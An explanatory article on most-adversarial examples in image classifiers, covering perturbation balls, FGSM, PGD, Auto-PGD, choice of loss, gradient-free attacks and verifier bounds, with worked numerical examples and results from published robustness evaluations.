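# Most-adversarial examples: using the highest-loss input to find weaknesses in deep learning models

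## What is a most-adversarial example?

A most-adversarial example is the input with the highest loss among all the inputs within a small, fixed distance of a given one. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on a single input. Researchers search for these examples to find out where a model fails and to check whether a proposed defence against manipulated inputs works. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, and the distance is usually so small that a person can hardly tell the altered picture from the original. In their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a typical case, in which a network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a faint, carefully computed pattern changes the label to "airliner", with 99% confidence.

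### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. For a photograph, the numbers are each pixel's brightness in each colour channel. A neural network computes a score for every possible label, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and returns the label with the highest probability. The scores depend on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

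The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. As the probability of the true label falls towards zero, the loss grows without limit.

A gradient is a list of slopes. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which shows how a slight change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and then adjusts all of them slightly to reduce it. An attack is an algorithm that searches for a high-loss or misclassified input. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that the attacker treats the parameters as fixed and optimises over the input instead. The gradient with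 respect to the input shows whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also computes this gradient, so anyone who has the model can get it with little computation.

### The perturbation ball

The search needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace the photograph of the pig with one of an airliner. The limit is a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original. The ball's shape depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring distance.

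Under the l-infinity norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single number. The ball is then a box, and an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance and gives a round ball. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers. Under an l1 limit, an attacker does best to concentrate the entire allowed change in a few pixels. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes the result as looking like salt-and-pepper noise.

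A common setting for images is ε = 8/255 in l-infinity. Image files store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1. An ε of 8/255 therefore lets each value move up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used this size on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by the full eight steps gives a change of size 0.031 in l-infinity, 1.74 in l2 and 96 in l1, so ε can only be interpreted together with its norm.

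All of this assumes that the true label is the same everywhere inside the ball. The loss at an altered picture compares the model's output with the label of the *original* picture, because nobody has labelled the altered one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explicitly give this assumption as the reason for restricting attackers to small changes. Uesato and colleagues also use it to make the search practical, since with a small enough ε they can look for high-loss points without knowing each one's correct label.

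*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers one principled limit on the size of a change. It argues that a classifier should not react to changes finer than the precision of the sensor or file format, which for 8-bit images means changes below 1/255. The paper also uses a much larger ε of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and defends it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink and people can easily read the altered digits. Neither argument covers every image, and a large enough ball contains some inputs whose true label is different.

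### The formal definitions

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) formally defines the term and presents a competing notion of the hardest nearby input. Here F is the classifier, θ its parameters, x the original input, y its true label and L the loss.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Minimal perturbation | the change δ with the smallest norm ‖δ‖ such that F(x + δ) ≠ y |
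| Most-adversarial example | the point x′ with the largest L(θ, x′, y) such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε |
| Adversarial loss | the value of L(θ, x′, y) at the most-adversarial example |
| Adversarial risk | the average of the adversarial loss over inputs drawn from the data |
| Ordinary risk | the average of L(θ, x, y) over inputs drawn from the data |

Xu and colleagues call the fourth quantity the "global adversarial loss", though adversarial risk is the more common name. They also measure robustness for one input by the norm of the minimal perturbation, and average that over the data too. Finding the minimal perturbation means fixing the outcome (an error) and minimising the distance, whereas finding the adversarial loss means fixing the distance and maximising the loss.

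Standard training tries to reduce ordinary risk. Adversarial risk can never be smaller than ordinary risk, because the original input is one of the points in its ball, and the gap between them can be enormous. Uesato and colleagues point out that a model with low ordinary risk may still do arbitrarily badly on any particular input. They treat adversarial risk as a proxy for the highest loss over every input that could occur, which is even harder to find because it requires knowing which inputs can occur and what their labels are. Searching small balls around labelled examples avoids both problems but covers only the neighbourhoods of those examples. Uesato and colleagues count only neighbours that the data could produce, whereas Xu and colleagues count every point in the ball and warn that the worst one may not follow the data distribution.

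*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) compares further variants, in which the adversary moves each input by a fixed rule, may move it at random, or perturbs the data distribution as a whole. The risk never decreases from one variant to the next in that order, and much of the paper is about when the risks are equal.

A most-adversarial example is the highest-loss point in the ball, whereas an adversarial example is any point in the ball that the model gets wrong. If a model is good enough, it classifies even its most-adversarial example correctly, though with less confidence, and there may then be no adversarial example to find. With three or more labels, the highest-loss point can be correct even when the ball contains an error. Suppose that at one point the model gives the true label a probability of 0.40 and each of two others 0.30. It is right, with a loss of 0.92. At another point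 it gives the true label 0.45 and a wrong label 0.50, so it is wrong, but its loss is only 0.80. A search for the highest cross-entropy would choose the first point and miss the error.

If the highest loss in the ball is below 0.69, however, the model cannot make an error anywhere in the ball, because the true label always has more than half the probability. Uesato and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using a different loss, the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. This difference is negative when the model errs.

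The same distinction matters for theory. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) separates adversarial risk counted in errors from adversarial risk measured by a smooth loss. The paper cites a proof that no convex loss, including the logistic loss in the example below, guarantees that minimising the second risk also minimises the first for every data distribution.

### A worked example

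Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, a and b, and computes the score 3a − 4b. It answers "positive" when the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. For the input (0.5, 0.2), whose true label is positive, the score is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so the classifier is correct. The loss is the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two labels. For an input labeled positive, it equals log(1 + e^(−score)), which is 0.40 here.

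The attacker may now change each input by at most ε = 0.2, which confines the point to a box (an l-infinity ball). The loss rises as the score falls, so the worst point in the box has the lowest score. Lowering a and raising b both reduce the score, and neither change limits the other, so the attacker makes both in full and reaches the corner of the box at (0.3, 0.4). This corner is the most-adversarial example, with a score of 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7 and a loss of 1.10.

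The gradient gives the same answer without inspecting the formula. At the starting point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is about (−1.0, +1.3). Following its signs, we decrease a by ε and increase b by ε, which reaches the same corner. In general, the worst l-infinity change lowers a linear model's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.2 × (3 + 4) = 1.4.

The minimal perturbation is a different point. To make the model err at the least cost, the attacker needs to lower the score by only 0.7, and a move of 0.1 in each input does it. That leads to (0.4, 0.3), where the score is exactly zero and the answer flips to "negative". Other norms give other points again:

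| Norm | Worst point for ε = 0.2 | Score there | Loss there | Size of the minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (0.3, 0.4) | −0.7 | 1.10 | 0.1 |
| l2 | (0.38, 0.36) | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| l1 | (0.5, 0.4) | −0.1 | 0.74 | 0.175 |

The l1 attacker leaves a alone and spends everything on b, which has the larger weight.

Under both definitions, the model errs somewhere within ε if and only if the minimal perturbation is no larger than ε. But the definitions select different points. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues objected that a defender can easily defeat an input that only just crosses the decision boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. In the example, moving the threshold from zero to −0.1 restores the correct answer at (0.4, 0.3) but not at (0.3, 0.4). In *Wild Patterns* (2017),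 a history of the field, Biggio and Roli accordingly recommend minimal perturbations for studying how sensitive a model is, and confident errors within a fixed distance for judging its security.

The same arithmetic applies to models with more than two inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model of this kind to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. They then moved every pixel by 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign, which raised the error rate to 99%. For such a model, this step finds exactly the highest-loss input within the box.

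### Why look for the worst point?

The oldest reason is security. An attacker who wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, or an advertisement to get past an ad-blocker, chooses the input for that purpose, so the model's average accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how it will perform against an attack. Analysts record their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, knows, and is allowed to change.

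The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or none and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the design of the network but not its parameters.

The most-adversarial example is the same point in all of these cases, because it depends on the model, the input and the ball. The searcher's knowledge affects only the odds of finding it. This is a good reason to give the searcher full knowledge of the model, and evaluators generally do. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that the designer of a defence should assume the attacker knows how it works. They add that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box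 ones, but not the other way round.

A second reason to look for the worst point applies even without an attacker. The loss at the worst point is a ceiling for the loss at every other point in the ball, whether sensor noise, image compression or a smudge on the lens moves the input. Random testing gives no such ceiling. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, and if none appeared, the tester could not tell this system from one that never fails. If an adversary tries hard to cause a failure and cannot, that is much stronger evidence of reliability, but not proof, because a better adversary might succeed.

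The search also finds errors that no test set contains. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found an adversarial example close to every sample they tried, in every network they studied, including networks that performed well on ordinary test images. They compared their method to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice of finding training examples that a model gets badly wrong and training on them again, but adversarial examples did not exist until someone computed them. Goodfellow and colleagues liken the process to one in which a model requests labels for new points, except that a crude rule replaces the human labeller by copying the label of the nearest original example. Mądry and Kolter list alignment as a motive alongside security and safety, arguing that people need to understand how machine learning fails.

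### From spam filters to the min-max objective

Biggio and Roli date the first adversarial examples to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could fool a linear filter and leave the message readable. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed the same soon afterwards. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues extended such attacks to nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, and tested them on malicious PDF files. Their attacker looks for the most confident error within a maximum distance of the original file, which is the most-adversarial example, although they don't use that term.

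Szegedy and colleagues brought the subject to deep networks in the same year and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change, measured in l2, that makes the network output a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays within its legal range. The exact solution was too hard to compute, so they approximated it. They also added the resulting examples to the training data and reported a test error below 1.2% on MNIST, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard penalty on large weights. The error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers.

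Their method was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the single step along the gradient's sign, which is exact for a linear model but only a rough approximation for a deep one. This step was fast enough to make it practical to generate fresh adversarial examples throughout training. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images produced by this attack before such training and 17.9% after it.

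Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

**min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]**

Here S is the set of allowed changes, usually an l-infinity ball, and E stands for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, which gives the most-adversarial example. The defender then chooses the model parameters that minimise the average loss on these examples, known as the adversarial risk. Robust optimisation has long used formulas of this form, which Mądry and colleagues trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

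Adversarial training is the attempt to solve this problem in practice. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw a batch of training inputs with their labels.
2. Run an attack to find a high-loss point in the ball around each input.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss at those points, with the original labels.

In one cycle on the two-input classifier, the attack returns (0.3, 0.4). A training step of size 1 at that point changes the weights from (3, −4) to about (3.2, −3.7), and the highest loss in the ball falls from 1.10 to 0.99. The model still misclassifies the worst point, so training would have to continue. The MIT lecture notes justify the third step with Danskin's theorem, which concerns functions defined by a maximum. Under the theorem's conditions, the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters equals the slope of the plain loss at the worst point. Deep networks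 do not strictly meet the conditions in the notes, and the method also assumes that step 2 has found the maximum.

If the adversarial loss on an input is close to zero, no attack, known or unknown, can fool the model with an allowed change to that input. Mądry and colleagues saw this guarantee as the formula's great merit, because it was unclear what earlier defences protected against. But the guarantee holds only if the loss is the true maximum over all allowed changes, and they warn in the same paper that one can never be sure a given attack has found the "most adversarial" example.

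For a linear model, the signs of the weights determine which point in the ball has the highest loss. A deep network's loss can rise and fall many times within the ball, and there are too many points to check them all. At ε = 8/255, a brightness value that is not near either end of its scale has 17 permitted settings, so with 3,072 such values, the ball around one CIFAR-10 image contains about 10^3780 distinct images. In practice, researchers run an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in a direction that increases the loss and returns to the ball whenever it leaves, and they report the highest loss it reaches. Uesato and colleagues stress that this figure is only a lower bound on the true adversarial risk. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a named attack, is an upper bound on its accuracy at the true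 worst points, so a stronger attack can only lower it.

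## How do attacks search for the highest-loss point?

Most attacks on image models follow the gradient of the loss uphill within the perturbation ball. They differ in the number and size of their steps, where they start and which loss they try to raise. A poor choice on any of these can make an attack miss the highest-loss point.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack takes a single step:

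**x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))**

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the slope is zero). Goodfellow and colleagues named this attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it needs only one gradient. They derived it by treating the loss as linear near x. For a linear model, the step reaches the highest-loss corner of the l-infinity box, as it did with the two-input classifier.

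A deep network's loss bends, however, and the slope at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the ball. Suppose that only one pixel may change, by up to ε = 0.2 in either direction, and that the loss follows straight lines between these values:

| Change to the pixel | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.32 |

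At the original image, the loss increases with the pixel's value, so FGSM moves the pixel by the full +0.20. It overshoots the peak at +0.08 and ends with a loss of 0.32, lower than the loss it started with. The highest loss is in the opposite direction, at −0.20.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

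**xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))**

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. (The attack climbs, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) A full attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
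4. Project the result back into the ball, and record it if its loss is the highest so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing budget allows, and return the best point from all the runs.

In the one-pixel example with α = 0.05, PGD starts at the original image, moves to +0.05 and then to +0.10, which is past the peak. The slope there points back, so PGD returns to +0.05 and keeps alternating between these two points. Their losses are 0.80 and 0.82, and the search never reaches the point between them where the loss is 0.92. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this cycling, which fixed steps produce, to stop attacks early. A strong PGD attack may need thousands of steps, but stopping a run once it begins to repeat itself does not weaken the attack, because further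 steps add nothing.

A run that starts at −0.10 does better and reaches the worst point, −0.20. It steps to −0.15 and then to −0.20, and when the next step takes it to −0.25, the projection returns it to −0.20. Only starts to the left of the valley at −0.05 reach the worst point, and these make up 37.5% of the interval. One random start therefore has a 37.5% chance of finding it, and five have a chance of about 90%.

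The projection is easy to compute in the usual balls. For l-infinity, the attack clips each pixel's change to between −ε and +ε. For l2, it scales the whole change down to length ε if it is longer. For l1, it moves every pixel's change toward zero by the same amount, stopping any that reach zero, until their absolute values sum to at most ε. Pixels must also stay within the legal brightness range.

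The projection has to happen during the search, not just at the end. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) took existing l1 attacks, which limit the total change to an image, and added a limit on the change to any single value. Attacks that enforced both limits at every step had success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than attacks that ran without the new limit and clipped the finished result. Clipping at the end discards part of the change, and by then the attack can't move it to other pixels.

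The step size is harder to get right. An attack with small steps may end before it reaches the edge of the ball, while large steps can jump over peaks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST digits at ε = 0.3. This moves a pixel by at most 0.4, enough to go from the centre of the ball to its edge but not from one edge to the opposite one. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), Gowal, Uesato and colleagues tested the popular combination of sign steps, cross-entropy and a fixed step of about ε/10 on many models and four image collections, and found it suboptimal every time. They suggest starting with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step separately for each pixel, and cutting the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again after three quarters of it. They advise tuning these settings with a single start, then spending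 the remaining computation on restarts.

### Auto-PGD

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets the step size automatically. Ordinary PGD uses the same step size regardless of how many steps it takes or whether the loss is still rising. In the paper's experiments, the loss usually levelled off after a few steps, so taking many steps did not guarantee a strong attack. With APGD, the user chooses only the number of steps.

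Auto-PGD begins with a step of 2ε, the full width of the box. In the one-pixel example, a step of that size carries even plain PGD from the original image to the right edge of the box and then across to the worst point at −0.20. With a budget of 100 steps, Auto-PGD reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last review and the step size was not halved at that review. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which damps sudden reversals while the steps are large.

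The attack therefore spends its early steps exploring the ball and its later steps refining the best point found. In the example, when PGD is stuck between +0.05 and +0.10, halving the step and resuming from +0.10 moves it to +0.075 and raises the loss from 0.82 to 0.90.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six variants of PGD on 43 models that other researchers had trained to resist l-infinity attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. But the average gain was small. Robust accuracy averaged 54.84% under the most dependable PGD variant and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that it doesn't need tuning for each model, which is why it became part of AutoAttack, the field's standard set of four attacks.

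*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) adapts Auto-PGD to search for minimal perturbations. Its variant adjusts the ball's radius, ε, for each image during the attack, so a tester can search for the smallest successful change in one run instead of repeating the whole attack at different values of ε.

### What 100,000 random starts found

A climbing search stops at a local maximum, a point with a higher loss than everything immediately around it. A deep network's loss can have many local maxima in one ball, and researchers before 2017 had concluded that they could not find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They took a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image until the loss stopped rising, and compared the end points.

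The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and their directions from the original image were close to perpendicular. On the straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some end points lay in directions where the loss at first decreased from the original image, so a single FGSM step would not have gone there. For each image, the final loss values formed a narrow cluster without outliers, and the clusters were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

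If every run of the attack ends at about the same loss, it matters little which local maximum it reaches. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would therefore withstand all such attacks.

They also said that their experiment does not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. If one random start in 33,000 led to a higher maximum, 100,000 starts would find it with a probability of about 95%. If only one in ten million did, 100,000 starts would miss it 99% of the time. Such small targets are plausible in high dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a region half as wide as the ball along every axis fills only about one part in 10^236 of the ball's volume. A peak could therefore have a broad base in every direction and still never be reached from a random start. The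 study gives good evidence about the points that PGD usually finds, on a few images and two kinds of network, but hardly any about the highest point in the ball.

### How search effort changed the verdict on one network

The same paper reports how an adversarially trained MNIST network fared under attacks of increasing effort, at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
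| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Every row of the table is for the same network. A tester who used only FGSM would have reported an error rate of 4.4%, less than half the rate under the strongest attack in the table.

These results date from 2017, and stronger attacks followed. The team trained another network by the same method and invited others to attack it. The public leaderboard, in *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), lists the network's accuracy as 96.36% under FGSM, 92.52% under 100-step PGD and 89.62% under the same PGD attack with 50 restarts. Gowal and colleagues lowered this to 88.21% using only well-tuned PGD. When the leaderboard closed to new entries in May 2022, the lowest accuracy was 88.00%,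 from an attack that Siyuan Yi submitted in August 2021.

The best attack fooled the network on 1,200 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 364 for FGSM and 1,038 for PGD with 50 restarts. PGD therefore missed existing errors on at least 162 images, even with 50 restarts. The conjecture about PGD holds up fairly well here, since four years of work lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. But that drop also shows that a search can stop improving before it has found every error. Even the resulting accuracy of 88.00% is only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, which requires an exact solver to establish.

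For other networks, extra effort makes a far larger difference. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) attacked 42 image networks at a tiny ε of 0.375/255, first with 10-step PGD and then with 100-step PGD, each with five starts. The longer attack lowered the measured robustness of ViT-B/16, a widely used transformer network, by 27.7 percentage points. The drop was only 1.7 points for a network with the same architecture trained on unlabelled images with a method called DINO. A short attack can overestimate one model's robustness much more than another's, so a ranking based on it could be wrong.

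Shirian and colleagues found an even clearer sign of incomplete search. Their Auto-PGD attack on a ViT-B/16 network succeeded on 63.50% of images under an l1 limit alone, but on 67.25% when they also prevented any single value from changing by more than 4/255. Every change allowed under both limits is also allowed under the l1 limit alone, so a complete search could not have succeeded less often with only the l1 limit. The attack must have failed to find some errors under that looser limit.

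### Which loss should the attack raise?

With more than two labels, the point with the highest cross-entropy can be one that the model gets right even though the ball contains an error. The table scores two such points under cross-entropy and two alternatives explained below, with the true label's probability listed first:

| Probabilities | Answer | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
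| (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) | correct | 1.05 | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| (0.45, 0.46, 0.09) | wrong | 0.80 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The two alternatives rank the lower point higher, but an attack that maximises cross-entropy prefers the upper one and reports that the model survived.

A model can classify one altered version of an image correctly and misclassify another that has a lower loss. *SDM* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) shows this for a CIFAR-10 image. One version has a loss of 1.196 and is classified correctly, with a probability of 30% for the true label, 20% for the next most likely label, and the rest spread over the other eight. The other version has a loss of 1.057 but is misclassified, because the true label has a probability of 35% and one wrong label has 57%. Liu, Hu and colleagues looked for images on which PGD failed and another attack succeeded, and found such cases on 1.5% to 3% of images across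 several networks.

The margin loss, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner popularised, removes the mismatch. It works on the network's scores z, before their conversion into probabilities:

**margin loss = (highest score among the wrong labels) − z_y**

Here z_y is the score of the true label. The margin loss is the difference that Uesato and colleagues use, with the sign reversed so that the attacker maximises it. It is positive exactly when the model errs, so if the ball contains any error, the point with the highest margin loss is also an error.

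Cross-entropy can also fail for numerical reasons. Suppose a network gives three labels the scores 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying all its scores by 100 leaves every answer unchanged, but the probabilities of the wrong labels fall to 10^−87 or less. 32-bit arithmetic rounds these probabilities to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model on which the gradient vanished this way for almost every pixel. The model's accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but about 41% under other attacks. Dividing the scores by a constant made the gradient useful again. The vanishing gradient is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them.

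The margin loss avoids the conversion into probabilities, but its size still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, "logits" being another name for the scores:

**DLR loss = (highest score among the wrong labels − z_y) / (highest score − third-highest score)**

Multiplying all the scores by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves this ratio unchanged. Like the margin loss, it is positive only when the model is wrong. Over the 43 models, changing Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered several times as much as the automatic step size. The margin loss averaged 49.46%, close to DLR, but on individual models it did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

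No single loss works best in every case. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, 40-step PGD reduced accuracy to 93.2% with cross-entropy but only to 94.0% with the margin loss. Even a loss that ranks all points correctly can be hard to maximize, because the highest-scoring wrong label may change from place to place and create separate peaks. Gowal and colleagues give an example with one input and three labels. Moving the input to the right brings one wrong label's score closer to the true label's but never above it, while moving it to the left raises the other wrong label's score above the true label's. An attack that maximizes the margin loss moves left or right depending on its random start, so with two starts it succeeds 75% of the time.

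Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, runs the attack separately for each wrong label, raising that label's score relative to the true label's. Two runs then always find the error in the example. Gowal and colleagues prove that the method finds the optimal attack for any linear model on a convex set of inputs if each wrong label gets at least one run. The proof does not extend to deep networks in general, but the idea often helps there too. When Croce and Hein aimed the DLR loss at nine wrong labels in turn, the measured accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 48.41% to 35.93%.

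Liu and colleagues combine several objectives in a single search, called Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM). It first lowers the probability of the true label. In later stages it pushes down the labels that compete with the leading wrong one, so that their probability flows to that rival, and each stage starts from where the last one ended. They tested it at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 networks with two kinds of adversarial training, the standard method and a variant called MART. The table gives the share of test images on which each attack produced an error:

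| Attack | Standard adversarial training | MART |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 57.28% | 49.37% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 56.28% | 53.70% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% |

On the MART network, Carlini and Wagner's much older attack achieved most of SDM's improvement over PGD, while on the standard network only SDM improved much. Across the defences tested, SDM came within 0.25 points of AutoAttack using 15% to 20% of the computation. But on the standard CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD found slightly more errors than SDM at ε = 16/255 and above.

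Average loss can also mislead a tester who uses it to compare models, because similar losses in one ball do not guarantee similar robustness in a larger one. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), two adversarially trained models had average cross-entropies only 0.052 apart after 20-step PGD at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.2, their robust accuracies differed by nearly 60 percentage points.

### Searching without gradients

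Sometimes an attacker has no useful gradient. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the model's scores. A defence may also include an operation such as rounding, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, or its gradients may be too small or noisy to follow.

One solution is to estimate the gradient by trial. Uesato and colleagues use a method from 1992 called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). At each step it does the following:

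1. Draw a random direction by choosing +1 or −1 for every pixel.
2. Evaluate the loss a short distance along that direction and the same distance the opposite way.
3. Divide the difference between the two losses by the distance between the two points, and multiply the result by the direction. This gives a rough estimate of the gradient.
4. Average the estimates from many random directions, take a step, and project back into the ball.

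The two-input classifier with score 3a − 4b shows why this works. Along the direction (+1, −1), the score rises at a rate of 7, which gives the estimate (7, −7). Along (+1, +1), it falls at a rate of 1, which gives (−1, −1). The average of the two is (3, −4), the exact gradient, obtained without using the formula. With thousands of pixels, the estimates are much noisier, and each direction requires two evaluations of the network. However, SPSA measures how the loss changes over a finite distance, so it can detect a slope where the loss is flat or jagged at the finest scale.

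Square Attack changes a randomly placed square patch of the image, keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error, and tries again elsewhere. It keeps the altered image near the edge of the ball throughout, and it uses neither gradient estimates nor the network's parameters. Croce and Hein gave it 5,000 evaluations per image. On the MNIST network from the leaderboard, it left 88.56% accuracy, while both of their Auto-PGD attacks left 90.57%, so it found errors that the gradient attacks had missed. It also beat them on a CIFAR-10 defence with poor gradients, leaving 20.44% accuracy against 32.34% for the better Auto-PGD attack.

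Random search is much weaker than gradient attacks where the gradients are informative. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack, a random search, and 44.28% under Auto-PGD with targeted DLR loss. Gradient-free search is therefore most useful as a check on gradient attacks. If it finds errors that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack was not close to the worst case.

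## How close do attacks come to the true worst point?

Comparing two attacks can show that one missed errors, but not that the better one found them all. Showing that requires an upper bound on the loss across the ball, which verifiers can supply. A verifier is a program that analyses the whole ball instead of trying points in it, and aims either to prove that the model makes no error there or to find one. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

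### Bounds from both sides

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the relation as an inequality:

**loss at the point an attack found ≤ highest loss in the ball ≤ upper bound from a verifier**

The left side is easy to get, because any point in the ball works. For the right side, interval bound propagation is the method that takes the least compute. It replaces every number in the network with a range and computes the range of each result layer by layer.

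A tiny classifier shows how far apart the two sides can be. It takes one input x, computes y = max(x, 0) and then the score 3 + x − 2y, and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The function max(x, 0) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common nonlinear part of image networks. It leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The original input is 0.5, with the label "positive", and ε is 1.5, so x ranges from −1 to 2.

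The score peaks at 3 when x is zero and falls on both sides, to 2 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The worst point is therefore x = 2, with a loss of 0.31. A gradient attack that starts to the left of zero moves to the left end and finds a loss of only 0.13. Interval propagation uses the bounds x ≥ −1 and y ≤ 2, so the score is at least 3 − 1 − 4 = −2 and the loss at most 2.13. No input produces that score, because y is 2 only when x is 2, but interval propagation bounds x and y separately. Neither the attack nor the interval bound proves that the classifier is right everywhere in the ball, although it is.

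Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, distinguish two kinds of verifier. An incomplete verifier, such as interval propagation, works with an enlarged set of possible outputs and may leave an input undecided. A complete verifier works with the exact set and settles every input if it has enough time, but leaves some undecided under a time limit.

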